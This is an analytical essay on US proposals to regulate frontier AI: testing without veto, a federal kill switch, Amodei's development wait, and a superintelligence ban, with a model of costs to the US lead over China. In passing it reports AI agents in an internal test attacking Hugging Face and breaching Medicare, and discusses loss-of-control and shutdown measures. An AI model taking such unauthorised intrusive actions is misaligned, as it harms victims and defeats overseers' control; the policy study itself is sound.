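| OpenAI's blueprint | Public release of one of the most capable models | Test it and recommend changes | Unfavourable findings made public; unspecified penalties for breaking the rules | Company proposal |
| AI Kill Switch Act | A model does something risky that its developer did not intend | Order a shutdown | Loss of the model | Introduced in the House in July |
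| Dario Amodei's plan | Training, internal use or release of a frontier model | Block any of the three | A blocked model or a compulsory wait | Outline for a law |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Training with 10^25 operations, or any of six listed traits | Pause development, then grant or refuse charters | Loss of the company; up to 20 years in prison | Introduced in September |

### Tests without a veto

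OpenAI published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) on 2 June, the day Trump signed Executive Order 14409. In it, the company asks Congress to make CAISI permanent and give it more money, staff and access to classified computers. Once CAISI was ready, it would have to evaluate the most capable models before their public release. It could recommend changes but not block a model. The developer would publish the findings and explain how it had responded.

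If CAISI missed its legal deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. This limits how much testing could shrink the American lead, but models would get the least testing in the busiest months. CAISI has sometimes needed weeks to test a single model, and developers can release several in that time. Congress could avoid most of this problem by paying for enough testers.

OpenAI also proposes that outside assessors examine powerful models that companies use internally, which the current government review does not cover. But OpenAI's proposed duty to report serious incidents covers only deployed models. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were part of an internal test, so OpenAI might not have had to report the attack under its own plan.

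OpenAI wants its proposed federal law to replace state laws on the same risks, such as California's SB 53. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objects that OpenAI specifies this provision far more fully than the measurements, thresholds and assessors on which the rest of the proposal depends. Congress could cancel state rules years before the federal replacement worked. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei prefers a federal minimum that states can exceed.

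### A federal off switch

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). Rozen's *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers* (2026) reports that it would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in a "loss-of-control scenario".

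Keeping an off switch ready takes almost no development time, so this bill threatens the lead much less than a compulsory wait would. But it would have done little about the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI itself did not know at first that its agents were responsible, so officials would not have known to shut them down. Officials also can't switch off an open-weight model running on someone else's computers.

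Frazier (2026) complains in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it is unclear who would use such a switch, what it would turn off and when. The last two questions matter most for premise 4. Read broadly, risky and unintended behavior includes an agent downloading the wrong file. If the only remedy is to turn off the whole model, officials must either ignore minor incidents or cut off every customer, as happened with Fable 5 in June. A switch that could stop one agent or one training run would be much easier to use.

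### Amodei's speed limit

Amodei first called for slower progress in September, in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. On 30 November he outlined a law to bring it about. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a full stop as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) lists the plan's five parts. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine models for dangers such as hacking, biological weapons and loss of control, and the government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the same access as employees. Companies would have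 to wait before using a much stronger model to help improve later ones. Finally, the law would limit how fast capabilities advance across the industry. Parekh describes this limit as a set of capability thresholds that a model could cross only with matching gains in safety and security.

The plan would close the largest gap in Trump's order, because a company could no longer avoid review by keeping a model internal. Anthropic had proposed some of the enforcement measures in June. According to The Decoder, its framework included civil penalties for false statements and a system for assigning evaluators, so that companies could not choose the most lenient one.

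The wait is meant to prevent recursive self-improvement without human involvement. Parekh puts the legal wait at 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself, during which it can still use the new model for safety and security work. Amodei, quoted in *Today's AI safety posts* (Reece, 2026), argues that even a short delay prevents the tightest loop, where a new model starts improving its successor at once.

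Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that once self-improvement takes off, six more generations of Claude would bring AI to the level he fears. Waiting 14 days at each generation would delay that point by 84 days, and waiting 90 days would delay it by about 18 months. The longer wait could make a real difference to safety research, while the shorter one mainly gives people time to look at each model before using it.

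A law would also have to define what counts as a much stronger model. Successive Claude Sonnet models have sometimes gained only a few points on Anthropic's index, and a company could avoid the wait by advancing in similarly small steps. Regulators could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that had completed a wait, instead of with its immediate predecessor.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed a different limit on the same day. They want "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", which Reece contrasts with Amodei's concern about speed. A fixed ceiling would threaten the American lead more than a speed limit would. An American company that waits 90 days can then resume development, but one that stops at a ceiling gives a Chinese lab as long as it needs to catch up. OpenAI's ceiling would rise as safety methods improved, so its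 effect on the lead would depend on how quickly they improved.

### The Sanders–Casar ban

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September. It would permanently outlaw systems that beat people at most mental tasks, and systems able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill would also pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. The pause would begin immediately and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems.

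In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an early summary of the bill, Sanders and Casar propose a "corporate death penalty" for companies and up to 20 years in prison for individuals. They compare the prison term to existing penalties for illegally developing nuclear weapons.

The compute trigger is low. Mistral's 3,000 chips could do 10^25 operations in just over three months. The European Union's AI Act uses the same figure, but only to decide which models face extra safety requirements. The trigger would also become less effective over time. Epoch AI estimates that better methods reduce the compute needed to match a given model sixfold a year. At that rate, after one year of the pause, a company could stay below the limit and match a model that takes 6 × 10^25 operations today.

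A second trigger depends on a system's capabilities rather than compute. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the bill forbids anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of six "precursor" traits. The first is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and another is the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. The sponsors said in September that today's models can do both. By their description, the bill would outlaw the models that American companies already sell, and network defenders would lose tools that hackers abroad could keep using.

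Reason is a libertarian magazine that opposes most regulation, but this reading follows closely from the bill's text and the sponsors' statement. Congress could fix the problem by setting the threshold for each trait above what current models can do.

The sponsors' case depends on how likely they think disaster is. Sanders says that a driver heading for a cliff should brake, not just ease off the accelerator. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that several employees of leading AI companies agree, including a researcher in OpenAI's Safety Systems group. If they are right about the danger, avoiding it would justify losing the lead. But a superintelligence that escaped control in Beijing would be as dangerous as one that escaped in San Francisco. The bill would make international agreements a goal of US policy, but the American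 pause would start without them.

### Prospects in the next Congress

Both bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers. Senate Democrats have promised comprehensive AI legislation, Stanton reports, but Steven Cohen of Columbia University expects President Trump to veto anything they pass. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Amodei's proposals have been poorly received outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026).

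Casar's best hope may be a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, which he thinks some Republicans could support. He would first need to define the term, which Reason found that the September bill uses once and never defines. That will be hard. At Google's lab, for example, AI writes most of the code but people are still involved in most changes, so lawmakers would have to specify how much human involvement makes this legal.

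### What a 90-day wait would cost

On 3 December the best Chinese open-weight model was 93 days behind on Raschka's measure. If each compulsory wait delayed the next American model by the full 90 days while Chinese labs continued at their usual speed, one wait would cut the American lead to three days. After waits for three successive generations of models, China would be 177 days ahead.

If Chinese labs make progress only by learning from American releases, each 90-day American delay also delays them by 90 days, and the lead is still 93 days after three delays. Both countries reach each new level of capability up to 270 days later, which gives everyone more time to prepare.

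The truth probably lies somewhere in between. If *L* is the lead, *d* the delay from each wait, *n* the number of waits and *s* the share of each delay that also slows China, then

new lead = *L* − *n* × *d* × (1 − *s*).

Ninety days is too high a value for *d* under Amodei's plan, because staff could continue their research with the previous model during the wait. If the new model made them 20% faster, 90 days of work without it would equal 75 days with it, so the wait would delay them by 15 days. The table shows the lead in days, starting from 93, with negative numbers where China would be ahead.

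| Share of the delay that also slows China | Each wait costs 90 days: after one | After three | Each wait costs 15 days: after one | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | −177 | 78 | 48 |
| Half | 48 | −42 | 86 | 71 |
| All | 93 | 93 | 93 | 93 |

How much time a wait loses depends on how much the new model speeds up research. If the model doubled the speed, a 90-day wait would set the developer back 45 days, and three waits could use up the whole lead. A wait therefore shortens the lead most when AI contributes most to its own improvement, which is also when people most need time to check what they have built. That is a good feature in a safety rule, but the hardest choice between safety and the lead would come later.

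A longer lead would make delays easier to accept. Amodei thinks American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of China, according to Parekh. Three full 90-day delays would total about nine months, leaving the United States about three months ahead if it started with a 12-month lead, or three months behind if it started with six. Amodei would offset the delays with tighter chip controls, a block on Chinese access to foreign data centres and stronger action against distillation. Ahmed thought such measures might produce a gap of nine months at most, which would just cover three full delays.

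The plan also has a loophole that could put Anthropic at a greater disadvantage. If Anthropic sold a new model during the wait, Moonshot could use it for AI research while Anthropic's own researchers could not. Anthropic could delay the sale until the wait ended, and the government could test the model during the wait so that the two delays overlapped. Anthropic could also try to block customers from using the model for AI research, but that use would be hard to distinguish from ordinary programming.

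### Whether regulation loses the race

The most common objection to binding rules is that China will overtake the United States while American companies spend time complying with them. Vice President JD Vance warned in Paris in February 2025 that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry". The next month, OpenAI told the government that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030. In May, the House passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, but it did not become law.

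In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, collects these examples and calls the reasoning behind them the "Regulation Sacrifice". He argues that it wrongly assumes that a lead lasts, that regulation seriously slows developers, and that going faster makes a country safer overall. He adds that if each country drops its safeguards because the others might, all of them end up more exposed.

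Abiri's evidence on the first assumption is that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from nine percent to two percent in 13 months. Percentages are a poor measure of a lead, but the estimates in months also show that each American advantage is short. Abiri underrates the fact that American companies keep gaining new ones. A short lead reduces the benefit of moving fast, but it also means that a three-month delay could be enough to lose the lead.

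On the second assumption, Abiri relies mainly on environmental law. He cites a review of research that found generally small effects on competitiveness, and he credits emissions standards with creating Tesla and the Chinese carmaker BYD. The comparison is imperfect because a foreign carmaker must meet American emissions standards to sell in America, while an American AI law would not bind Moonshot's research in Beijing. There is some better evidence from AI itself. China has required companies to pass a security assessment and register public chatbots since 2023, and its labs have stayed close to the frontier. American companies kept their lead in 2026 with California's SB 53 in force. But the Chinese rules focus heavily on political content, and SB 53 mostly requires companies to publish and report information. These examples show that a country can stay competitive under light rules, but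 not that it could do so with a 90-day wait, which works by slowing companies down.

Third, Abiri argues that deregulation makes hacking, biological weapons and uncontrollable AI more dangerous. The agent incidents of 2026 support his claim about uncontrollable AI, and mandatory monitoring would have reduced that danger with little effect on the American lead. American rules would do less to prevent misuse, because a criminal who can't get help from Claude can download Kimi or GLM. Abiri is right that racing without safeguards is a poor way to improve security, but his argument supports inspections and monitoring much better than a long unilateral pause.

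Axios reported in December that David Sacks, the Trump adviser who had praised the accord, had dismissed Amodei's November plan as "regulatory capture". He meant that a large company was seeking rules to protect itself from competitors. Amodei (2026) had already complained of this accusation in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

Anthropic could benefit from its own proposals. It already has evaluators inside the company, so requiring them would burden its rivals more, and the tighter export controls it wants would hold back Chinese competitors. But Parekh notes that the rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, which spares most start-ups. The proposed wait would also apply first to the company with the strongest model, which in December was Anthropic, and a company trying to protect its position would not normally ask for that. The charge of protecting its own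 position fits OpenAI somewhat better, because the most fully specified part of its blueprint would free it from state laws.

The current system favours incumbents too, since officials left many smaller developers out of their briefings on the voluntary framework. A published law with clear thresholds and a right of appeal would make a newcomer's obligations clearer. Congress can also judge each rule by which competitors it would burden and whether it would reduce a real danger, without determining Anthropic's motives.

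### Slowing down with China

An agreement with China would avoid most of the disadvantages of slowing down alone. In late July, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*). They did not ask for an immediate pause, but they wrote that society may need "the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026), which no government currently has.

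AI Futures Project uses "pacing" to mean controlling when developers build AI above a given level of capability. Each side would need a way to check that the other was complying. Large training runs are the easiest to find. A run of 10^26 operations over three months needs about 32,000 chips, which with their cooling draw roughly 45 megawatts, enough for tens of thousands of homes. A run of 10^25 operations needs a tenth of that power and could take place in an ordinary data centre. Like the Sanders–Casar trigger, a limit based on a fixed amount of compute would need regular revision.

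Inspectors would also need to know what the chips were doing. This is difficult because a model in reinforcement learning spends much of its time producing answers, as it does when it serves customers. Records from the chips and tests of each finished model could help.

A required waiting period before companies use new models internally would be the hardest rule to check, because a company could break it without building anything or using more power. Inspectors would have to see who had used a new model and for what. Evaluators stationed at the companies could do this, but the Chinese government is unlikely to welcome American evaluators at Moonshot, and the usage records would reveal research methods that both governments want to protect. A first agreement would therefore work better if it covered large training runs rather than waiting periods.

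Verification does not have to be perfect. If inspectors discovered a secret project within 60 days, a Chinese lab could gain about 60 days by cheating, which is less than the American lead in December. A lead therefore lets the United States accept an agreement it can't fully police. China has no such margin, so it would have more reason to insist on strict inspections of American companies.

Official talks have not come close to this. American and Chinese officials held their first formal dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026 the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. The hotline could prevent a misunderstanding if an American AI agent broke into a Chinese ministry, but only if the developer reported the break-in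 much faster than OpenAI reported the Medicare breach.

The hotline does not restrict what either country may build, and it is unclear whether the "joint guardrails" that Trump announced in November would. Amodei wants talks to continue alongside tighter chip controls, and the Sanders–Casar bill also pairs export controls with international agreements. Beijing may be reluctant to accept limits on its training runs from a government that is also trying to deny it chips. American negotiators could offer to relax some controls in exchange for inspections, but that would give up part of the compute advantage that Amodei relies on to offset the delay.
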